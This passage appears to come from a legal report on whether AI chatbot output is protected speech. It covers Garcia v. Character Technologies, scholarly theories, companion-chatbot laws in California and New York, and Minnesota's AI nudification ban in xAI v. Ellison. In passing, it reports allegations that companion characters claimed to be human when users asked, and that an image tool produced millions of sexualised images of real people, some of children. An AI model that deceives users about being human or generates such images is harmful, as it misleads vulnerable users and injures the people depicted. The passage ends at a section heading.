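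The missing explanation does not seem hard to supply, since the conversations were largely dialogue and plot. But Conway had another doubt, drawn from Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on social-media feeds. Barrett reasoned that if people at a platform decide to exclude a message and write an algorithm to find it, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this kind of delegation.

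AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objects that Barrett was discussing how platforms curate other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes new text. Barrett also raised questions about the platform's rights and did not answer them. Character Technologies relied on the rights of users, who may value a message regardless of who chose its words.

Conway also held that the app was a product under Florida law to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it. Some of the alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to submit complaints, fit that distinction well because they don't depend on what the characters write. But the distinction fits the characters' human mannerisms poorly, because a complaint that a chatbot seemed too human is hard to separate from a complaint about its words. A novelist who gives a character a stammer,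 for example, is making an expressive choice.

### How little the ruling settled

Conway declined, on the arguments she had heard, to hold that chatbot output is protected, but she did not hold that it is unprotected. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, imagines the defence lawyers reading her phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again once there was evidence. Other judges need not follow a trial judge's opinion, and a finding that the output was speech would not necessarily have defeated the claims about age checks and reporting tools.

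No appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The case settled in January 2026, according to Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*

Later cases have come close to the question of whether AI output is speech without resolving it. California's SB 976 restricts the personalised feeds that social-media companies may show children without a parent's consent. Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in August 2026, describing such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than speech. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms showing "interesting" content are not protected, according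 to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

The mirror comparison partly fits a companion chatbot, which adapts to its user. But unlike a feed, which arranges existing posts, a chatbot composes sentences that may contain ideas the user did not bring to the conversation. In the New York rent-software case, Judge Caproni treated recommendations as commercial speech even though software had generated them.

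Google must defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That does not imply that AI output isn't speech, because a defamation claim assumes that somebody published a statement, and the First Amendment has never fully protected defamation.

The other dispute concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A victim's widow responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on that defence could address the question Conway left open.

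### The right to receive what a model writes

Legal scholars were already debating AI output before Garcia sued. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) accept that a model has no rights but argue that three sets of rights held by humans are at stake.

The paper first argues, with some hesitation, that the developer has speech rights. A company that selects training data and adjusts a model with human feedback resembles a newspaper that hires reporters and sets their procedures. But the company's staff have not seen most of what the model will write and could not have predicted it. Users also have rights as speakers, because they use models to research and draft their own work. Several appeals courts protect people who film the police in public because a recording helps them speak later, and a model can do the same.

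Volokh and his co-authors rely most on the user's right to listen. Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law had required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's rights, and did not need to find that the foreign sender had any. People likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though he is dead and cannot claim speech rights himself.

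The practical appeal of this argument is that it would stop a state from forbidding chatbots to criticise the government or discuss abortion. Otherwise, the developer might be unable to challenge such a law because it had not chosen the words. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in Garcia with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives a similar warning.

An argument based on listeners' interests needs a limit, because people also learn from thermometers and cloud formations, and nobody thinks a rule about thermometers restricts speech. Language is a sensible limit, since developers design chatbots to produce text that people will understand as language. The argument also leaves room for regulation. If the right exists because information is useful to users, it gives companies little ground for misleading them, and Volokh and colleagues suggest that some disclosure rules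 may be valid for this reason.

### The argument that output is nobody's speech

Salib (2024) reaches the opposite result by elimination in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. The designer of a political video game tries to make it convey a message, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model wants it to be able to write almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about the subject and have no message to convey about it. Nor do developers treat it as a fault if a model names a different favorite Beatle than they would.

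The chatbot's answer is not the user's speech either. Someone who asks a friend for a poem has not written it, although the words become her speech if she reads them, likes them and recites them in public. The model has no constitutional rights. A company has speech rights only because the people in it do, so it cannot have a speech right in output that none of those people has expressed.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights but considers those rights weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused entry. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California's prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates. Salib concludes that a state may regulate AI output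 if it has a legitimate reason that is not a pretext.

Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants this result partly for safety reasons. He fears that future models could help people make weapons or attack infrastructure, and he thinks effective laws must limit dangerous output before anyone is hurt. Strict scrutiny would defeat many such laws. These concerns are a reason to hope his legal argument is right, but they don't establish whether output is speech.

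One gap in the legal argument is that it requires a speaker to have a particular message, while the Supreme Court has been less strict. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who had admitted marchers with few restrictions and had no single theme. But a parade organiser at least knows who is marching, so *Hurley* does not resolve the objection that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

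The second gap concerns listeners. Courts defer heavily to the government at the border and in prisons, which may explain *Mandel* and *Pell*. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation for what he had published. Since that was also an immigration case, he argues, the difference must be that the organiser lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. *Bridges* shows that a resident speaker gets strong protection, but it doesn't follow that an ordinary reader at home gets only weak protection, and *Lamont* suggests otherwise. Salib treats *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which did concern the Court, but the decision rested on the addressee's rights. The Court did not specify a level of scrutiny, so judges could protect chatbot users without applying the strictest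 test to every rule.

Salib's account also suits a general-purpose model better than a companion character, because somebody gave the character its name, temperament and history, much as a game designer would. But the complaint in Garcia alleged that even characters designed by users depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. A person who writes a short description may recognise the character's style without having imagined any of the conversation.

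### Must a speaker know what is being said?

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) propose a different test, under which speech is something the speaker can identify with certainty at the moment of saying it. They think this condition went unnoticed for two centuries because all speech met it.

Austin and Levy illustrate the test with invented websites. One uses ordinary code to publish any photograph that is at least 70% purple, as a rough way of finding plums. It makes mistakes, but the programmer wrote the rule and can explain them. Another website uses machine learning and identifies plums correctly 88% of the time. Its programmer supplied examples, and the rules were produced by gradient descent, a mathematical procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its errors. She cannot fully explain those rules or foresee where they will fail. Austin and Levy conclude that the purple filter's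 choices are its programmer's speech, but the plum detector's are not. Their examples concern sorting posts, but they apply the conclusion to AI companies too.

This test is hard to reconcile with existing law. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court protected a bookseller from punishment for an obscene book whose contents he might not have known. The book's author knew what was in it, but a newspaper company has speech rights even though its owners read its articles only after publication. So does a painter who throws paint at a canvas without knowing exactly where it will land. The test is also all or nothing. A developer that could predict 99.9% of its model's answers would have no stronger claim than one that could predict half.

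Another difficulty is that certainty concerns only the speaker, whereas the addressee in *Lamont* had a right to his mail regardless of what the sender knew. In *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, Moses (2026) offers a simpler rule, under which output has no protection when the model generates it, because the model is not human. He adds that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without "some connection to a user or receiver." A companion chatbot always has a receiver, so this qualification leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

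Branum, who works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects to all these theories on practical grounds. If the Constitution protects human words but not machine words, someone must tell them apart. She imagines a campaign volunteer who instructs an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it to write posts for weeks. No detector can establish whether the volunteer endorsed a particular post, so officials might instead require everyone to prove that they are human, which would end a good deal of anonymous speech. She accepts that her objection is weaker for companion chatbots, because everyone knows which company provides the chatbot.

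### Training a model to hold stated values

Developers increasingly write down the values and character they want a model to have and train it to follow them. Volokh and colleagues mention this practice as the case in which a model's output most plausibly expresses its developers' ideas. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) went further in Garcia, arguing that developers make expressive decisions whenever they train and fine-tune a model.

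Salib replies that values are too general to turn output into a message. A model trained on Buddhist values will still discuss the weather and the history of Yucatán. He compares training to raising a child. A kind child may say she loves her aunt because her mother taught her to be kind, but nobody would attribute the remark to the mother, who may privately dislike the aunt.

The comparison with a child is imperfect because a child grows up to have her own opinions and rights. A company sells access to its model, publishes the output under its brand and can retrain the model if it dislikes the results. These facts make the company look more like a publisher than a parent, but control alone does not make the output the company's speech, since a manufacturer also controls its products without speaking through them.

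A better approach is to consider each output individually. Suppose a developer's published policy is that its model will not write insults about religious groups, and the model declines a request for one. People at the company made that decision and the model carried it out, as in Barrett's example of an algorithm that excludes a chosen message. The answer about rootworms reflects no comparable decision. Much of what a companion character writes falls between these cases. It may respond sympathetically to a lonely user because it was instructed to be warm, although nobody decided how it should respond to that user's troubles.

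Stated values can therefore strengthen a developer's claim that some of its model's output is the developer's own expression. The claim should be stronger when the written value is specific, when the developer has tested that the model follows it, and when the developer corrects departures from it. No court has adopted this approach. A developer that calls an answer its own expression will also find it harder to claim immunity under Section 230 or to describe a harmful answer as an unforeseeable accident.

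Salib allows that training a model by rating its answers as good or bad might be expressive, even if the answers are not the rater's speech. A law dictating which values a developer must teach a model could then raise a First Amendment question whether or not the model's output is speech.

### The laws in New York and California

New York's companion chatbot law, S-3008C, took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law with protections designed for minors. No court appears to have issued a First Amendment ruling on either law yet.

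SB 243 applies to AI systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs," according to Feinstein and Floyd in *SB 243*. It exempts some video-game characters and voice-activated speakers, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that these lose the exemption if they can discuss certain sensitive subjects or form relationships. A general-purpose assistant that people also treat as a confidant may therefore fall under the law.

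The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines several kinds of duty, which a court would have to examine separately:

| Duty | Where | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is not human | California, if a reasonable person would be misled; New York, for everyone | Notice |
| Repeat this at least every three hours | California, for known minors; New York, for everyone | Notice |
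| Remind the user to take a break | California, for known minors | Notice containing advice |
| State that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | California | Notice resembling a warning |
| Maintain a procedure for responding to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Both | Design rule |
| Refer a user who expresses such thoughts to a crisis service | Both | Notice |
| Include in the procedure measures to prevent self-harm content | California | Output restriction |
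| Take reasonable measures against certain sexual content | California, for known minors | Output restriction |
| Report crisis referrals to the state each year | California, from July 2027 | Report |

The notice that a chatbot is not human is the easiest to defend. It states a fact about the company's own product, and California requires it only when someone might otherwise be misled. The Supreme Court approved the purpose of preventing deception in *Zauderer*. Garcia alleged that many characters claimed to be human when users asked. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, but that law covers only bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote.

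A company could object, as the satirists did in the deepfake cases, that the notice spoils the fiction. The objection is weaker here because a company can put the notice in a corner of the screen, outside the conversation. New York's repeated reminders are harder to justify for an adult who has used the same character daily for a year and knows it is an AI. But the Second Circuit allows a state to compel a commercial disclosure even when there is no deception, and one sentence every three hours is a light burden.

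*Zauderer* fits crisis referrals less well, even though they look like simple factual notices. In *NIFLA*, the Court declined to apply that lenient test to the clinics' notice partly because the notice described somebody else's services, as a crisis referral also does. The state has good arguments under a stricter test. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, the referral appears only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and it does not make the company promote something it exists to oppose.

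A requirement to prevent self-harm content restricts output based on subject matter, so it would face strict scrutiny if the output is protected speech. The line might fall where it did in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), in which Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but let the state punish assisting it, even through words. A chatbot that discusses grief or a novel about suicide is far from assisting suicide. California's law is more carefully drafted than a flat ban because it requires a company to maintain a preventive procedure and does not make every harmful sentence a violation. A court would still ask whether the procedure had to suppress supportive conversations as well as dangerous ones.

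The sexual-content rule covers images of sexually explicit conduct and messages directly telling a minor to engage in it. Much of this material is unprotected when the recipient is a child, which gives California a strong defence. The rule is also narrow, and would generally not cover a text-only romantic role-play that contains no such instruction.

The annual report mostly contains the number of referrals and a description of the company's procedures. The Ninth Circuit treated disclosure of such facts about a company's own operations favourably in the climate case. Private enforcement makes all the duties more significant because an injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) notes that California's earlier bot law gave individuals no such right.

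### Age checks

SB 243's special rules for minors apply only when a company knows the user's age. A legislature that wanted to cover more minors would have to require age checks, and the leading case on those is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The case concerned a Texas law that required websites with a substantial amount of sexual material harmful to minors to verify that visitors were adults. The material was obscene for children but legal for adults, who objected to giving up their anonymity to see it.

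Six justices upheld the law. They reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, who have no right to it, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. They therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the law required strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content. Branum quotes her warning that the First Amendment "prevents making speech hard, as well as banning it outright."

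*Paxton* would help a state that required age checks before a chatbot produced sexually explicit material. It offers much less support for checking the age of everyone who wants a companion, because most companion conversations are not obscene, even for minors. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let California create a new category of speech unfit for children. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Branum also compares the chatbot suits to *Brown*.

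If chatbot output is not protected speech, a state can call any age or identity check an incidental burden of regulating unprotected material. Branum fears that states would then extend *Paxton* from pornography to ordinary online discussion.

### Children's design rules

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code regulates online services that children are likely to use. The Ninth Circuit blocked its risk-assessment duty in 2024, and a trial judge then suspended the entire law. In March 2026, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit lifted part of that suspension because the trade association NetChoice had not shown that the law's coverage was invalid across its many applications. The court kept the block on some limits on manipulative design and the use of children's data because those limits depended on vague ideas about a child's well-being.

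For companion chatbots, this makes challenging a single duty more promising than challenging a whole statute. Requirements such as a reporting button or a crisis procedure are fairly definite, but "social needs" is vague, and companies could reasonably question whether a friendly recipe assistant meets any. California's sexual-content rule is clearer because it borrows a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct. A future ban on "emotionally manipulative" chatbots would need similar precision, and it would have to distinguish manipulation from the warmth that draws many people to companion chatbots.

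### Health warnings

Courts have been less willing to uphold required notices about harm than required plain statements of fact. Colorado required social-media platforms to notify young users about social media's effects on their health after an hour's use in a day and late at night. In November 2025, a federal judge suspended the requirement, finding that it was probably unconstitutional compelled speech. In the Texas litigation that led to *Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the age checks but blocked health warnings on pornography sites because it found their claims too contentious for *Zauderer* to apply. The Supreme Court's decision did not address those warnings.

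A law requiring companion apps to warn that they damage children's mental health would meet the same objection. Researchers disagree about how often companions cause harm and how often they relieve loneliness, and one case cannot settle the question. California's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" is milder and almost certainly true, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the longer glyphosate warning, which was also milder and almost certainly true, because of its overall message. The reminder to take a break is advice, not fact, so it does not fit *Zauderer* either. If a court struck down both the suitability statement and the reminder, the statement that the chatbot is not human could remain because it makes no claim about harm.

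## Minnesota's ban on AI nudification tools: xAI v. Ellison

California's companion-chatbot law asks companies to take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. Minnesota went further in 2026 by banning "nudification," the use of software to make a real person appear undressed. A company is liable whenever its tool produces such an image, even if it tried hard to prevent that. xAI, which is also fighting California's training-data law, sued because its Grok Imagine tool generates and edits pictures. A trial judge left the ban in force without ruling on the First Amendment, and the Eighth Circuit then suspended the ban without giving reasons.

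### What the law forbids

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, software "nudifies" a picture or video if it alters or generates one to show an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part is that person's. The law uses the definition of intimate parts in Minnesota's criminal code, which is broader than the word "nudification" suggests. It covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

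The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures on their behalf. It also bans anyone from advertising such a service. It does not penalise users. Its one exemption is for software that requires a user's "technical skill," meaning that a person applies substantial skill and judgement in controlling the result. Traditional photo editing fits that description, but it is less clear whether editing programs that now include AI features do.

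The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The statute does not require the company to have known about the image. It has no exceptions for consent, art, medicine or journalism.

The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. Legislators had heard from three women whose trusted friend had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One testified that she missed two months of work and went into debt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also cites an estimate that one social-media site's new editing tool produced 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days,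 about 23,000 of them showing children. The office has elsewhere identified the tool as Grok. Minnesota could therefore point to people the technology had already harmed, whereas California and Hawaii had defended their election laws mainly with predictions about voters.

### A case about delay

xAI sued on 27 July and two days later asked for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have stopped the law from taking effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the law was signed. The two sides could not agree on a pause in enforcement, so he scheduled a hearing on a preliminary injunction for 19 August. The U.S. Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI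 in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

Minnesota argued that xAI had caused the urgency itself by waiting to sue. Opponents of the state's new ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification ban, had all sued by 3 June. The state also argued that xAI risked losing only money, which damages could replace. The second argument is weaker because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, so xAI might never recover its losses.

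Frank refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm." He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State," since xAI did not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing these images. xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, and *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he took the changes into account.

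Frank did not decide any First Amendment question. According to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. His ruling is therefore not evidence that the ban is constitutional.

xAI appealed the same day and disputed the finding of delay. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges who grant such relief normally consider the chance of success, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI, but they may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay. News reports describe the whole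 law as on hold. However, xAI had asked the trial court only to stop enforcement against itself, so other companies should be cautious about relying on the order.

### A tool or a picture

Minnesota mainly argues that the ban regulates conduct, in this case whether a tool may have a certain feature. On this view, Grok Imagine is not speech, and any speech belongs to the users who make pictures with it. The state compares the ban to laws against software that breaks the digital locks on films, and cites a ruling that treated code for 3D-printed guns as not expressive. It also cites Judge Conway's decision in Garcia to treat a chatbot app as a product.

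xAI replies that the law applies because of what users' pictures show. One of its precedents is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A burden on the means of making speech can therefore violate the First Amendment. Minnesota answers that the plaintiff in that case was itself a newspaper.

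xAI has the better of this exchange. Lock-breaking software works in the same way whatever film is behind the lock, whereas an image generator breaks Minnesota's law only if the picture shows certain parts of a real person's body. *Chiles* also warns states against turning speech into conduct by renaming it. Minnesota would still win the point if AI output is nobody's speech, which no court has settled.

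The state also says that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company forbids them to nudify real people and has sued some who did. That argument depends on xAI's policy and the statute covering the same images. xAI says the statute also covers harmless images of people in swimwear. If so, the company and its users share an interest in keeping those images legal.

Minnesota argues that even if the pictures are speech, the ban is content-neutral and needs to survive only intermediate scrutiny. It relies on nude-dancing cases in which courts upheld restrictions aimed at crime around the clubs rather than the dancers' message. The comparison is poor because the harm here comes from the picture itself. A court that treats the pictures as speech will probably apply strict scrutiny, although Minnesota has better precedents for meeting that standard than California had in the election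 cases.

### Images of children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against distributing sexual material that used children under 16. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the material was obscene, which would have meant showing, among other things, that it lacked serious value. The Court placed such material outside the First Amendment because producing it requires the abuse of a child, its circulation prolongs the injury, the profits encourage more abuse, and any value it might have is slight.

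In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's extension of the federal child pornography ban to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The government had argued that such images could encourage offenders and make real abuse harder to prosecute. The Court reasoned that the images recorded no crime and their production created no victims. It added that the government may not ban protected speech to suppress unprotected speech.

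Minnesota's brief cites *Ferber* for the claim that AI-generated sexual images of children have no First Amendment protection. That claim is too broad after *Ashcroft*, which protects images of wholly invented children unless they are obscene. But HF 1606 covers only identifiable people, and the Court in *Ashcroft* expressly declined to consider innocent pictures of real children that had been altered. It observed that such images affect real children's interests and so are closer to those in *Ferber*.

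In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit considered an image a man had made by placing a child's face on a picture of adults. The court did not treat the image as automatically unprotected, since no child had taken part in the conduct shown, but it upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny because the image harmed the child it appeared to depict. That precedent gives Minnesota a strong defence for applying its law to such images, and *Moody* requires a court hearing a facial challenge to count that application in the law's favour.

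### Intimate images of adults

State supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law under strict scrutiny in the case of a man who had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain intimate images and then shared them. Vermont's court also applied strict scrutiny when it upheld a similar law in *State v. VanBuren* (2019). In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the state was protecting privacy, not suppressing a message.

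The court in *Casillas* refused to create a new category of unprotected speech, although Minnesota's brief cites the decision as showing that such images are "constitutionally unprotected." The court upheld the statute because it was narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. The statute applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the person depicted did not consent. It also had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. HF 1606 has none of these limits, so *Casillas* helps Minnesota establish a compelling interest much more than it helps show that the law is narrowly tailored.

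The earlier laws also punished people for sharing real images. A fake does not disclose a private fact, though viewers who believe it may treat the victim just as badly, and the victim never chose to create an image. Punishing people for creating images is a larger step, because *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects a person's right to possess even obscene material at home, although the Supreme Court later refused to extend that right to sexual images of children. Minnesota answers that the injury to dignity occurs when the tool makes the picture, and that the tool has already shared it with one person, the user. Its witnesses support a more practical version of this argument, saying they feared going out or applying for jobs because they could not know who had the images.

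In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff thinks Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California had with its election law, because intimate images are easier to regulate than political speech. But he thinks xAI has strong arguments too, chiefly that the ban applies even when the person depicted consents.

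### Swimwear, satire and consent

xAI says that the ban covers shirtless men, ordinary swimwear and political satire. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an AI picture of two state governors, one current (J.D. Pritzker) and one former (Chris Christie), as sumo wrestlers.

Minnesota accepts that its law can cover images of people in swimwear. Its brief distinguishes a competitive swimmer who poses in a revealing swimsuit from a fully clothed person whose image software has altered to show them in one, because only the swimmer chose to be seen that way. This is a coherent account of dignity, but it extends the law well beyond the images in *Ferber* and *Casillas*.

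The state says the law's definition already excludes parody because no reasonable person would believe it. That argument works for an image of two governors in a sumo ring, but it is weaker for a plausible fake of a politician shirtless at a lake, and readers have often mistaken satire for fact. The state also says a satirist can make an image of a shirtless strongman by hand in Photoshop. That argument would be unnecessary if the law exempted all satire, and it doesn't help people who lack the skill.

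The state makes much the same argument about consent. An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so the ban removes one way of making the picture without preventing her from expressing the same message. That may satisfy intermediate scrutiny, under which courts ask whether people have other ways to communicate. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota would have to explain why it needs to forbid an image that the person depicted requested. It could argue that software cannot reliably verify consent, but a legislature could put the burden of proving consent on the company.

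xAI's difficulty is the comparison of valid and invalid uses that its facial challenge requires. Minnesota says that xAI has offered a handful of examples of lawful images and no figures. The company's own complaint reports more than 70,000 referrals to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026. An as-applied challenge limited to consensual images or satire would avoid much of this problem.

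### Liability without fault

The central issue in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) is what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Supreme Court protected the bookseller in *Smith v. California* because sellers who feared punishment for books they had not read would also remove lawful ones. In *Ferber*, the Court likewise said that criminal liability requires some guilty knowledge. Minnesota's penalty is civil, but the prospect of paying $500,000 for one image could similarly discourage a company from offering a tool.

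Minnesota replies that xAI knows about the misuse, since it counts the illegal images, has suspended 50,000 accounts this year, and admits it can disable the feature selectively. But knowing that some users misuse a tool is different from knowing about a particular image. xAI says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against these images, but HF 1606 gives a company no defence when its filter fails, even if the filter is very good.

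A narrower statute could require reasonable safeguards, penalise companies that ignored known failures, exempt consensual images and cover fewer body parts. Minnesota would have to show that this version would protect people less effectively. It could plausibly do so, because a vague duty of care is harder to enforce than a ban and each failure creates a new victim. The changes xAI made to Grok in August could be useful evidence of how many lawful pictures a company must block to comply.

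### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

xAI's own proposed alternatives are laws that act after someone has made or shared an image. One is Minnesota's existing ban on sharing intimate deepfakes. Another is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. For fakes of adults, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to, and the image must not concern a matter of public interest. The maximum prison term is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. These limits resemble those in *Casillas*, and the federal definition of an intimate image does not include an inner thigh.

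Minnesota calls such laws "downstream fixes." An image can be removed only after someone finds it, and prosecutors need an offender they can identify and reach. According to evidence before the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made the images. xAI could reply that under *Alvarez* and the election cases, a state should try narrower measures first. But Minnesota had been trying one since 2023, and it says the volume of images on xAI's own service shows that these laws have not worked.

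The federal Act's removal rule is more controversial than its criminal provision. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. A request needs little more than a signature, contact details, the image's location and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent.

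Before the Act passed, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that its removal rule invites false complaints. The Act has no specific penalty for such complaints and does not require platforms to let the person who posted the image respond. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so deleting on request is their safest choice. The removal rule lacks the criminal provision's exception for matters of public concern, so it could cover newsworthy pictures. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against non-consensual images and had long sought a federal crime, opposed the removal rule for similar reasons. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself because of how people treated him online.

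Defenders of the rule can answer that a fake intimate image spreads within hours and that a court order would come too late. Congress could keep the deadline and still reduce the risk to lawful speech by penalising knowingly false requests and giving the person who posted the image a quick appeal.

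## Limits on dangerous technical output and on releasing models

Minnesota argues that a nudified picture injures its victim as soon as software makes it. A law forbidding AI models to give serious help with weapons or computer attacks would need a different defence, because technical instructions harm nobody until someone follows them, and most people who read about poisons or software flaws never misuse what they learn. No court appears to have ruled on such a law, but courts have ruled on speech that helps people commit crimes. Cases about computer code and film censorship are relevant to a more drastic measure, letting government decide whether a developer may release a model at all.

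### Incitement and instructions

The Supreme Court set the modern test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that the group might take revenge if the federal government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The Court reversed, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

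The *Brandenburg* test suits speech that persuades. A reader who has already decided to attack may need only the method, so weapon-making instructions can be dangerous even if their author urges no one to use them. The attack may also come a year later, too late to count as imminent. If *Brandenburg* governed instructions, a state could almost never punish them, even when the author wanted people to die.

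The Fourth Circuit refused to extend *Brandenburg* that far in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer had murdered three people after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the manual's publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. The court held that someone who intentionally helps a murderer does not gain First Amendment protection merely by providing that help in a book.

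To get an early ruling on the law, Paladin had made the extraordinary concession, in a formal stipulation, that it intended criminals to use the manual to plan and commit murders. The court thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book's text and marketing even without the stipulation, but it distinguished Paladin from publishers who merely foresee that someone might misuse their work. The parties settled in 1999, before trial.

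An AI developer is unlikely to concede that it wants to help murderers, and most developers' terms of use forbid requests for such help. *Rice* would support a law against deliberately offering a model for use in crimes, but it gives much less support for punishing the developer of a general-purpose model who tried to prevent the misuse.

### What the speaker knows

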